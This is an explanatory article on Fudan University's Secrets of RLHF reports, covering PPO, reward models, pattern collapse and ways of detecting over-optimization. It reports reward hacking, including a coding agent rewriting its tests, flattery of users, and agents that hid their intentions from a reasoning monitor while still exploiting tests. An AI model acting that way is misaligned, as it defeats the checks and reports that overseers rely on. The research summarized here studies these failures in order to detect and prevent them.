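# Fudan University's Secrets of RLHF Reports and the PPO-max Recipe

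## The two Fudan reports and the training method they examined

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI described the method in its 2022 report on InstructGPT, a precursor of ChatGPT, and Anthropic published its own version the same year. The outline was therefore public by 2023, but outsiders who tried to reproduce the method often failed, especially in the last stage, where the algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) updates the language model.

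Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published two technical reports titled *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models*. *Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, July 2023) examined the PPO stage, compared the tricks practitioners use to stabilize it, and combined the ones that worked best under the name PPO-max. *Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, January 2024) turned to the preceding stage, examining the reward model that supplies PPO's scores and the errors in the human comparisons used to train it.

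Each report has 27 authors, most of them from Fudan's natural language processing group. The first report includes three from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The second includes two from Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, and Fudan's Vision and Learning Lab also took part in it. Tao Gui, Qi Zhang and Rui Zheng are corresponding authors on both.

The group also released models, code and data. Its code repository, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), lists a Chinese reward model on 12 July 2023, an English reward model and an English SFT model (the language model after supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues) on 13 July, and an English policy model (the version that had gone through reinforcement learning) on 14 July. All have 7 billion parameters. The English models build on Meta's LLaMA-7B, and the Chinese one on OpenChineseLLaMA, which is LLaMA-7B with further pretraining on Chinese text.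 Citing "protocol restrictions", the group posted only the differences from the original LLaMA weights, which users have to merge with the originals themselves. It did not release the Chinese SFT model, so anyone who wants to repeat the first report's PPO experiments, which ran mainly on Chinese data, needs a different starting model. On 15 January 2024, three days after the second report, the group added its code for training reward models and an annotated copy of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotation gives each pair a preference strength, an estimate of how clearly one answer beats the other. The release also included a validation set that the group had cleaned with GPT-4.

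The first report also appeared as a workshop paper, *Delve into PPO: Implementation Matters for Stable RLHF*, with an almost identical abstract and an author list cut to 19. Zheng, Dou and colleagues presented it in New Orleans on 15 December 2023, at a workshop on instruction following hosted by NeurIPS (2023), a major machine-learning conference. According to the group's repository, it won the workshop's best-paper award. There is no other evidence for the award, but it is consistent with the programme, which gave the paper one of eight speaking slots. NeurIPS's *Call for Papers* promised double-blind review but no archival proceedings, so the long reports remain the versions to consult.

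### Why the group thought a study was needed

Zheng and colleagues describe repeated failure as a common result of training a language model with reinforcement learning, and trial and error as so expensive that researchers hesitate to enter the RLHF stage at all. Part of the expense is sheer bulk, since PPO for a chat model needs four large models that work together:

- the policy model, which writes the answers and which training updates;
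- the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model, from which trainers measure how far the policy has drifted;
- the reward model, also frozen, which gives each finished answer one score;
- the critic, or value model, which predicts at each token (a word or piece of a word) how much reward is still to come.

In *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course, Lambert says a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. Four such models take 56 gigabytes, not counting the optimizer's memory. The Fudan group ran its experiments on machines with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each.

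The other difficulty is that the reward is sparse. In a game, points arrive during play, but a chat model writes a few hundred tokens before receiving a single score, so the algorithm has to work out which tokens earned it. Zheng and colleagues attribute PPO's sensitivity to small changes in settings to this sparse reward and the enormous number of possible texts.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 announced the project in *FudanNLP团队最新成果,借助RLHF实现人类对齐的MOSS-RLHF来了*, which noted that OpenAI had named PPO as its algorithm for InstructGPT without releasing the training details. The article also reported a plan to build PPO-max into MOSS, a chat model that Fudan had already open-sourced. Rui Zheng, then a doctoral student, told the outlet that PPO was the key to stable training, while the quality of the reward model limited how good the result could be. One of the two reports covers PPO training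 and the other covers the reward model.

Researchers suspected that small details decide how well PPO works before chat models existed. PPO was developed on games and simulated robots, and researchers in those areas had asked how much of its success came from the algorithm as published. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found that much of PPO's improvement in reward may come from small code changes that papers barely mention. Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) compared many low-level choices inside a single implementation and found that policy initialization makes a significant difference. Neither group worked on language models. It was unclear whether their findings would apply when each action is one token out of tens of thousands, and testing this was a goal of the first report.

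### From example dialogues to a reward model

A pretrained language model can only continue text, so training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example dialogues until the model answers the way the examples do. The Fudan group trained its Chinese SFT model with two passes over a million filtered instruction samples, made up of 400,000 single exchanges and 600,000 longer conversations.

Imitation is not enough when nobody can write down the one right answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, name politeness, tone and harmlessness as examples, and observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In the next stage, therefore, the SFT model produces two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one.

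A reward model turns these choices into scores. To build one, the group takes a pretrained language model, removes the final layer that predicts the next token, and puts in its place a layer that outputs one number, which it reads off at the last token of the answer. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_w$ for the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the one the annotator rejected. The training loss on one pair is

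$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, published in 1952, in which the probability of preferring one item depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Minimizing the loss over many pairs raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones.

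The loss depends only on the differences between scores. As Liu and colleagues explain, adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the data don't determine the absolute level. A reward of 3 means nothing by itself, and two equally good reward models can produce numbers in quite different ranges.

The first report adds a language-modelling loss to the pairwise ranking loss, so the network also has to predict the chosen answer, token by token, through a separate output layer. Both terms should have a minus sign, but the report omits it from the plain pairwise formula and prints the language-modelling term with the wrong sign. Wang and colleagues print the pairwise loss correctly. For English, the group trained on 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, 118,000 about helpfulness and 42,000 about harmlessness. For Chinese, it hired professional annotators, who labelled 39,000 pairs.

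The resulting reward models mostly matched human preferences, and the Chinese model did better than the English one. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since most Chinese pairs contrasted a clearly better answer with a clearly worse one, while many English pairs were close. In one Chinese example, which asked who the gymnast Zou Kai is, one answer gave his birth date and birthplace correctly and a longer one invented both. The annotator chose the accurate answer, but the reward model scored the longer one notably higher. Among the English errors, the reward model tended to give low scores to answers that admitted to lacking information and high scores to confident answers with false content. Training a policy against such a reward model can therefore encourage long-winded, confident answers.

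The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs had almost stopped rising after 200 training steps, about a fifth of one pass through the data, and by that measure the 200-step model was as good as one trained for a full pass. But when the group used the 200-step model for PPO, the results were unsatisfactory. Held-out accuracy is the usual way of comparing reward models, but in this case it did not reflect a difference that affected PPO.

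### The reward at each token

In the PPO stage, the policy model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO adjusts the policy. At step $t$, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and $\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives that token.

The reward model's score $r(x,y)$ is only part of what the policy receives. Both reports subtract a KL penalty, an amount proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between policy and reference model, which measures how differently the two distribute their probability:

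$$r_{\text{total}} = r(x,y) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)\big).$$

The coefficient $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty, which keeps the answers varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Lambert shows that training code applies the penalty at each token. It takes the policy's log-probability for the token, subtracts the reference model's, multiplies the difference by $\eta$, and subtracts the result from the token's reward. The last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. Before the last token, the policy therefore receives only small penalties for drifting from the reference model, or small bonuses where it gives a token less probability than the reference model does.

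### Advantages, and one answer worked through

Each answer gets a single score at the end, which training must use to adjust the probability of every token. The simplest rule, raising the probability of every token in a high-scoring answer, is right on average but very noisy, because a token's credit depends on everything that happened to come after it. PPO instead uses the advantage, which is how much better a chosen token turned out than the critic had predicted. It raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest.

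Let $V(s_t)$ be the critic's prediction at state $s_t$, $r_t$ the reward at token $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. The one-step error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

It compares the prediction before the token with the reward for the token plus the prediction after it. As an estimate of the advantage, $\delta_t$ has little noise but depends heavily on the critic, and a bad critic makes it wrong. The opposite choice is to wait for the real rewards, which relies less on the critic and brings the noise back. Between the two lie the $k$-step advantages, which count $k$ real rewards and then fall back on the critic. They have a compact form:

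$$\hat{A}^{(k)}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \gamma^l \delta_{t+l}.$$

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages over all of them with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, so that longer looks ahead count for less. Collecting the terms gives

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ only the one-step error is left. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the real reward to come minus $V(s_t)$. (Zheng and colleagues print the $k$-step sum as running from $l=1$ to $k$, which would leave out the first error, and in their formula for $\lambda = 1$ the subscript $t+1$ should read $t+l$. Their final formula is correct.)

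Suppose the reward model gives a three-token answer a score of 1, and there is no KL penalty. The critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.4 before the third. The value after the last token is 0 because nothing remains to predict. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the calculation runs backwards from the third token, whose error and advantage are both $1 + 0 - 0.4 = 0.6$. The second token has error $0 + 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ and advantage $-0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.37$. The first has error $0 + 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$ and advantage $0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.37 = 0.4515$.

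| Token | Reward | Critic's prediction | One-step error (λ = 0) | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4515 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The critic's prediction dropped from 0.6 to 0.4 after the second token, so with $\lambda = 0$ the update would make that token less likely. But the answer ended with a score of 1, well above anything the critic had predicted, and at $\lambda = 0.95$ nearly all of that excess carries back to the earlier tokens. All three tokens now have their own advantage, even though the reward came only at the end.

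The KL penalty is subtracted from each token's reward. If the policy gives the second token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the log-probabilities differ by 0.69. With $\eta = 0.05$, the penalty lowers that token's reward by 0.035, and its advantage falls to about 0.335. The penalty also carries back to earlier tokens, so the first token's advantage falls to about 0.419.

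### The clipped update and the critic's loss

A policy-gradient step can go too far. A small change in parameters sometimes changes behaviour a great deal, and a policy that has collapsed then produces the bad data on which the next update trains. An earlier algorithm, TRPO, dealt with this by putting a hard limit on the KL divergence between the policy before and after an update. PPO has a version that turns the limit into a penalty, and a more common version that clips. The clipped objective starts from the ratio

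$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t|s_t)},$$

the token's probability now over its probability when the policy wrote the answer. PPO then maximizes the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big).$$

If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the probability of the second token in the example rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the ratio is 1.5. The token's advantage is 0.37, so the term would be 0.555 without clipping. Clipping limits it to $1.2 \times 0.37 = 0.444$, and a further rise in probability does not increase it. Taking the minimum makes the rule asymmetric by design. If the advantage were −0.2 and the probability rose by the same amount, the minimum would be the unclipped value of −0.3 rather than the clipped value of −0.24, so the update could still undo a move in the wrong direction.

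Clipping exists because trainers use each batch of answers more than once. They reuse batches because generating text takes a lot of compute, and Lambert gives two to six passes as the usual range. If a trainer made only one pass, without splitting the batch, the old and new policies would be identical when the update was computed, so every ratio would be 1 and clipping would have no effect.

The critic trains alongside the policy, on the squared difference between its prediction and the return:

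$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[(V(s_t) - \hat{R}_t)^2\big].$$

Zheng and colleagues define the return $\hat{R}_t$ as the discounted sum of the real rewards from token $t$ onwards. In the example, this return is 1 at every token. Lambert's implementation instead adds the critic's old prediction to the advantage, which gives 0.9515, 0.97 and 1. The two returns hardly differ when the answer is short and $\lambda$ is near 1.

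In each round of PPO, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. The reference model supplies its log-probabilities for the KL penalty, and the critic's predictions and the per-token rewards give the advantages. The policy and the critic then take several training steps on the batch, and the updated policy answers the next one. The first report also tries PPO-ptx, a variant from InstructGPT that adds a loss on ordinary pretraining text to the policy's objective, in case reinforcement learning damages the model's general command of language.

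Two separate limits act on the policy. The clip limits how far the policy moves from its version one round earlier, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the SFT model. Clipping alone cannot limit the total distance. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token whose probability starts at 1 percent and rises by a fifth each round reaches about 6 percent after ten rounds without ever being clipped. Over thousands of updates, the policy can drift far enough to produce text for which the reward model's scores no longer indicate quality, as happened with vanilla PPO, the baseline in the first report.

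## Pattern collapse and the signals proposed to detect it

Zheng and colleagues use "pattern collapse" for the failure they saw in their vanilla PPO runs. The policy settled into fixed ways of answering that earned unusually high scores from the reward model, but people did not find the answers any better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a simple case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept apologizing for inflated scores until the training run collapsed.

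Reward hacking is a broader term than pattern collapse. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, apply it whenever a model raises the measured reward while degrading or bypassing what the designers wanted. (Their survey comes from the same Fudan group and shares three authors with the first report.) The term covers a coding agent that rewrites the tests it has to pass, and a chat model that agrees with whatever each user believes. Flattery can look different in every conversation, so a policy can hack its reward without pattern collapse.

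A policy can also lose diversity without harm. Most people would call it an improvement if a policy learned to decline every request for help with fraud in much the same words. Pattern collapse requires both a loss of diversity and a high score that people don't endorse.

Pattern collapse differs from numerical divergence, in which losses or gradients grow without limit. Engineers notice divergence at once because the training curves shoot upwards. In pattern collapse, the curves look healthy because the optimizer is working, and the problem is which outputs the reward model scores highly.

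### Rising reward without better answers

To show this, Zheng and colleagues used vanilla PPO to train a policy that started from their 7-billion-parameter SFT model. The prompts were 20,000 questions on helpfulness and 8,000 on harmlessness. To save time, they ran most of these experiments on a random subset of their Chinese data and stopped each run once they had seen enough to compare methods. They plotted the reward, the training loss, and the rate at which the policy's answers beat the SFT model's.

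The loss converged smoothly and the reward rose. But higher reward did not correspond to better answers as judged by humans and GPT-4, so neither curve showed whether training was working.

PPO's losses and reward don't reliably reveal pattern collapse because of how they are computed. The policy loss, like the clip, covers only one round of change, so it doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from the SFT model overall. A policy that always answers in the same way earns very predictable rewards, so collapse could even lower the critic's loss. The reward can stay high during collapse because it comes from the reward model that the policy has learned to exploit.

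Miao, Ding and colleagues later found the same split on other models. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), they trained reward models on HH-RLHF, ran PPO on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with those of its SFT model throughout training. With an ordinary reward model and no KL penalty, the win rate fell markedly in the later stages. Although the judge was GPT-4, the result suggests that the Fudan group's Chinese data and in-house reward model were not the only cause of the problem.

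In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues also examined the distribution of reward model scores on a random sample of validation prompts. The distribution stayed the same while training was stable and grew a long tail after the collapse. An average can hide this change, since a score of 1.5 could mean that every answer rose from 1 to 1.5, or that 19 answers in 20 stayed at 1 and the last one jumped to 11. The group argues that each kind of data has its own upper limit on reward, so the best version of the policy should appear before the collapse. That would be a reason to stop early, but the tail only appears once the collapse has begun. And if the distribution doesn't change while training is stable, it can't show how much the policy has improved.

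### Perplexity, KL divergence and response length

Zheng and colleagues proposed watching three other quantities: the policy's perplexity on its own answers, its KL divergence from the SFT model, and the average length of its answers. In the collapsed runs, perplexity fell while divergence and length rose.

Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about the text it writes. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens it is

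$$\mathrm{PPL}_\pi(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big).$$

If the policy gives each token a probability of 0.4, the perplexity is 2.5; at 0.9, it is about 1.1. Under PPO, a pattern that keeps scoring well becomes more and more likely, and its perplexity eventually approaches 1.

The KL divergence rises if the SFT model would rarely have written the pattern. Its connection with perplexity is exact. Writing $\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{SFT}}(y)$ for the SFT model's perplexity on the policy's answer,

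$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t|s_t)} = \log\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{SFT}}(y)}{\mathrm{PPL}_\pi(y)}.$$

The left side, averaged over many of the policy's answers, estimates the divergence per token. The two signals therefore overlap, but either can change without the other, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Policy's perplexity | SFT model's perplexity on the same text | Divergence per token |
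|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Policy repeats a phrase the SFT model rarely wrote | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.92 |
| Policy repeats a phrase the SFT model often wrote | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.08 |
| Policy writes varied answers in a new style | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.34 |

In the third row, the policy has collapsed but the divergence has barely changed. In the fourth row, the divergence is about four times as large, but the answers are as varied as before and may well be better. Neither number alone is enough to classify these cases correctly.

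PPO makes answers longer only when the reward model prefers long ones, as the Fudan group's Chinese reward model did with the gymnast's biography. If the reward model favoured curt refusals, a collapsing policy would write shorter answers, and a trainer watching only for longer ones would miss the collapse.

The signals take almost no extra computation to collect. A trainer who applies a KL penalty already has the log-probability of every token under both the policy and the reference model, and counting the tokens adds negligible work.

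### How far the signals can be trusted

Zheng and colleagues say they chose their metrics by comparing the training of good and bad policies and looking for measurements that differed. They describe no test of these metrics on held-out runs. A stronger check would set a threshold using some runs, train new policies with other random seeds and reward models, and count how often the metrics crossed the threshold before human ratings fell.

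Such a threshold would be hard to choose. In all of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, including the stable ones, response length and perplexity shifted in the same way early in training. They suspect a bias in the reward model's preferences. A trainer who stopped when responses first lengthened would stop every run. The more useful sign is whether the shift levels off, which only becomes clear later. Some settings looked stable for the length of the experiment while their curves kept climbing, and the group predicted that longer training would end in collapse there too. That is plausible, but it is an extrapolation from the curves.

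KL divergence is also hard to interpret because it may rise along with reward. According to Zheng and colleagues, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2022 that the reward model's score grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. This is reasonable because, for a small change in the policy's parameters, the score changes in proportion to the size of the change, while the divergence grows with its square. Under this relation, a score gain of 1 at a divergence of 4 would become a gain of 2 at a divergence of 16. If the relation held, trainers could look for runs that deviated from it.

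Zheng and colleagues found the relation weak in smaller models, so it is not a useful measure there. They have little evidence that model size is the cause, though, because they worked mainly with 7-billion-parameter models and list the effect of model size among the questions they had not yet investigated. The relation also involves the reward model's score, so even a perfect fit would not show that people liked the answers more.

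Answers can also improve a lot with little divergence, as Zheng and colleagues found when they used a KL penalty and saw much better answers at a divergence of almost zero. Miao and colleagues' results suggest that the meaning of the divergence also depends on the prompts. On Llama2-7B, they took two policies trained with an ordinary reward model, one with a KL penalty and one without, and compared each against a policy trained with their own reward model. On harmlessness prompts, the penalty cut the share of comparisons that the ordinary policy lost from 63.6 to 34.9 percent. On helpfulness prompts, the share rose from 58.5 to 64.4 percent. Distance from the SFT model seems to have been mostly harmful in the first case and slightly useful in the second.

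The Fudan group's use of the signals is also somewhat circular, because the group chose them and then judged the various PPO tricks by their effect on the same curves. A KL penalty tends to keep divergence low whether or not the answers are good, so low divergence is weak evidence for the penalty. Stronger evidence has to come from people or GPT-4 comparing the answers.

The Fudan group found that these signals let it spot serious deviations promptly, but it had trouble using them to tell apart two models of similar ability. It also acknowledges that the work aimed at stability more than at final performance, that stability doesn't guarantee better results, and that the field still needs an indicator of quality during training.

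### Over-optimization and length bias

Research on over-optimization describes the same failure more generally. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a stronger, gold-standard reward model. The gold-standard model stands in for human preferences, so researchers can measure the decline without asking people. Wang, Tian and colleagues add that the gap between the two scores grows as optimization gets stronger and follows predictable mathematical forms.

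Reward can keep rising while quality falls because a reward model's score combines real quality with error. Suppose the model correctly scores an answer of quality 3 as 3, but mistakenly scores an answer of quality 1 as 5. As long as the policy almost never writes the second kind of answer, raising the score also raises quality. Once training has made that answer likely, further optimization lowers quality. Reward models make most of these mistakes on text unlike their training data, which is the kind of text the vanilla PPO policy ended up writing.

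Wang, Tian and colleagues cite work by Rafailov and colleagues on direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the human comparisons without a separate reward model or PPO. Models trained this way degrade similarly when the policy moves far from its starting point, sometimes before the first pass through the data is finished. PPO's implementation details can't explain that decline, so better settings may not be enough to cure pattern collapse, though they may still affect how soon it occurs.

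The survey even calls the decline "a structural guarantee" of optimizing simplified objectives, which seems too strong for any particular run. Miao and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking on the helpfulness prompts when they replaced the ordinary reward model with their own. Their runs made only one pass over the prompts, so longer training might still have produced it.

Wang, Tian and colleagues also object to using KL divergence as a warning signal. It adds up all differences between the policy and the reference model without regard to what they mean, so it can't distinguish a harmful change from a helpful one of equal size. A policy can adopt a flattering tone by changing the probabilities of a few words, which barely increases the divergence. They report that severe over-optimization routinely occurs even under strict KL limits. Their table of detection methods lists KL tracking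 as a computationally light method suited to large, global collapses, which roughly matches the first report's claim to catch serious deviations.

Studies of length bias are relevant to the length signal and support the Fudan group's suspicion about its reward model. Annotators often prefer longer answers because length looks like thoroughness, and reward models learn this preference. According to the survey, Singhal and colleagues found that answers grew steadily longer over training as models padded them with repetition and elaborate formatting, and that length accounted for a large part of the apparent gains from standard RLHF. Miao and colleagues credit Shen and colleagues (2023), several of whom also co-wrote the first Fudan report, with first revealing length bias in RLHF.

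Growing length is therefore common in RLHF, and is better evidence about the reward model than about the state of a particular run. Some of the growth may be useful, because people value detail. But Miao and colleagues' policies wrote substantially shorter answers than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter answers, so much of the extra length must have been padding.

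### Later detectors

Miao and colleagues also built a detector that looks at the content of answers as a reward model represents it. Their reward model, InfoRM, squeezes everything it has read into a short list of 128 or 256 numbers before it gives a score. Write $X$ for the answers, $Y$ for the annotator's choice and $S$ for the short list. Training maximizes

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\,|\,Y),$$

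where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards the list for predicting the choice. The second penalizes it for keeping anything else about the answers, such as sheer length, and $\beta$ sets how heavily.

The detector collects these lists for many answers from the SFT model and computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For a new answer with list $s$, it computes the Mahalanobis distance

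$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

which generalizes the number of standard deviations from the mean to many dimensions. If the SFT answers follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a known chi-squared distribution. With 128 numbers, the squared distance of an ordinary answer averages 128, and only one in a hundred exceeds about 168. The detector flags answers beyond that 1 percent line. The share of flagged answers is the metric, which the authors call MOP, for Mahalanobis Outlier Probability.

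MOP stayed low early in PPO training and rose sharply later. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label answers as hacked if they were highly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off-topic. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the hacked answers lay much further from the SFT answers than the normal ones did. In a practical test on Llama2-7B, Miao and colleagues used MOP to decide when to stop training against an ordinary reward model. The resulting policy did substantially better than the policy from the full run and also beat one trained with a KL penalty. This comes closer to a real test of a warning signal than anything in the first report, because the signal changed a decision and the results improved.

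The detector has weaknesses of its own. GPT-4 both labelled the hacked answers and judged the final policies, and none of the three labels covers confident falsehoods, which the Fudan reward models tended to overscore. The most unusual SFT answers were discarded so that the rest would fit a normal distribution. This makes ordinary answers look less varied than they are, so the detector may flag more than 1 percent of them. It also works only with InfoRM's compressed lists. In an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers, although the two kinds of reward model were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. Using the detector therefore requires training an InfoRM model, even if PPO uses another reward model.

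Work from 2026 mostly examines the models' internal states. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* compares the policy's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, for eight over-optimized answers and eight normal ones. It argues that these states can reveal over-optimization, though 16 answers make a small case study. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes classifiers that estimate, token by token, whether the model is reward hacking as it writes. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues describes the Evaluator Stress Tests of Shihab and colleagues, which check the reward model during training. These tests change an answer's formatting, separately damage its meaning, and compare how much the score moves. A rising reward is suspect if the formatting change moves the score more.

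All these signals become less reliable once training optimizes against them. Miao and colleagues also tried subtracting the Mahalanobis distance from the reward. MOP then necessarily stayed low, but better win rates gave separate evidence that the method worked. The survey gives a more worrying example from Baker and colleagues, who monitored the written reasoning of coding agents and caught reward hacking more often than they did by watching actions alone. When the training reward included the monitor's verdict, the agents learned to leave their intentions out of the reasoning and kept exploiting the tests.

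## Normalizing and clipping rewards, advantages and values

In pattern collapse, some answers earn scores far above the rest, and PPO pushes the policy towards them. One way to prevent this is to limit the size of the rewards and advantages used in each update, which Zheng and colleagues call score reparameterization. They also tested a similar limit on the critic. Papers use "scaling", "normalization" and "whitening" loosely for these operations, so the definitions come before the results.

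### Scaling, normalizing and clipping the reward

Reward scaling divides each reward by a running standard deviation. In the version Engstrom and colleagues studied, this is the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of past rewards. A chat model gets only one score per answer, so the scaled reward in the first report is $r(x,y)/\sigma(r)$, where $\sigma(r)$ is the standard deviation of the scores.

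Reward normalization also subtracts the running mean $\bar r$. Clipping then cuts off anything beyond a bound $\delta$:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\bar r}{\sigma(r)},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right).$$

Suppose the running mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 1.5. Five answers would then earn the following rewards.

| Raw score | Scaled | Normalized | Clipped at 0.8 | Clipped at 0.3 |
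|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| 2.3 | 1.53 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3.5 | 2.33 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5.0 | 3.33 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 11.0 | 7.33 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

With a bound of 0.8, the answers scored 5.0 and 3.5 both earn 0.8, so training can no longer favour the one the reward model rated higher. The bound also cuts the 11.0 to 0.8, which is the purpose of clipping. If that score comes from an error in the reward model, exploiting the error now earns no more reward than writing an ordinary good answer. But clipping limits high scores whether or not they are deserved, so it also removes the incentive to write an excellent answer instead of a good one.

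A tighter clipping bound removes more information from the reward. If the normalized scores follow a standard normal distribution, a bound of 0.8 clips about 42 percent of them and a bound of 0.3 clips about 76 percent. At 0.3, the reward indicates little more than whether an answer scored above the running average.

PPO-max applies the KL penalty after clipping the reward. If two answers' rewards are clipped to the same bound, the answers therefore differ only in their penalty, which is smaller for the one closer to what the reference model would have written.

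### Normalizing the advantage and clipping the critic's loss

Advantage normalization comes later in the calculation, after generalized advantage estimation has given every token its own advantage. It uses the mean and standard deviation of the advantages in the current minibatch, the group of answers behind a single gradient step:

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{\hat A_t - \mathrm{mean}(\hat A)}{\mathrm{std}(\hat A)}.$$

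Subtracting the mean can change an advantage's sign. The three tokens in the earlier example had advantages of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.60. If they made up the whole minibatch, normalization would turn these into −0.23, −1.09 and 1.33. Every token turned out better than the critic had predicted, but PPO would now make two of them less likely. A real minibatch contains thousands of tokens from many answers, so its mean is a more sensible standard of comparison, but advantages near the mean can still change sign. Trainers can also clip advantages, just as they clip rewards.

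Value-loss clipping leaves rewards and advantages alone and limits how far the critic's predictions move on one batch. In its usual form, the loss for a token is

$$\max\big((V-\hat R_t)^2,\ (V_{\text{clip}}-\hat R_t)^2\big), \qquad V_{\text{clip}} = V_{\text{old}} + \mathrm{clip}(V-V_{\text{old}},\,-\epsilon_v,\,\epsilon_v),$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the critic's prediction when the batch was written. Take an old prediction of 0.5, a return of 1 and a bound of 0.2. If the new prediction reaches 0.8, the clipped prediction is 0.7, and the two squared errors are 0.04 and 0.09. The loss is the larger one, 0.09, which no longer depends on the new prediction, so the critic stops moving on this token. If the prediction had fallen to 0.2 instead, the larger error would be the unclipped 0.64, and training would pull the prediction back up.

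The bound is in the same units as the reward, so a bound of 0.2 is loose when rewards lie between 0 and 1 but makes the critic learn slowly when raw scores range from −5 to 11.

### What the Fudan group found

Reward scaling made no visible difference. Zheng and colleagues saw the same patterns in their training curves with and without it, unlike Engstrom and colleagues, and concluded that stable training needs tighter constraints. (The caption to the same experiment credits scaling as well as clipping with improving stability. The main text is more specific and probably the better guide.)

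Earlier work on games and robots had generally found reward clipping useless or even harmful, but in the group's runs a strict bound kept training stable for a limited time. (The report says "advantage cropping" here, but the sentence is in its paragraph on reward clipping, so it almost certainly refers to the reward.) The choice of bound hardly mattered early in training. In the second half, looser bounds let the policy change more and reach higher rewards, though people did not necessarily judge the answers better.

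The slow drift of some runs, including the one with $\delta = 0.3$, led the group to predict that they would collapse later. The formula suggests why a tight bound may only delay the problem. Clipping caps the reward for each answer, but if padding reliably lifts an answer 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, the policy can pad every answer and get the maximum reward each time. As the running mean rises, the policy needs higher scores to keep getting that reward.

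Clipping advantages tightly had effects similar to clipping rewards, but the results were more sensitive to the settings, which were harder to choose. The group argued that the various operations should in theory have much the same effect, so it recommended constraining the reward rather than the advantage. It also recommended combining a loose bound with other limits on the policy, because a few trials can't identify the best bound when the reward and human judgement disagree.

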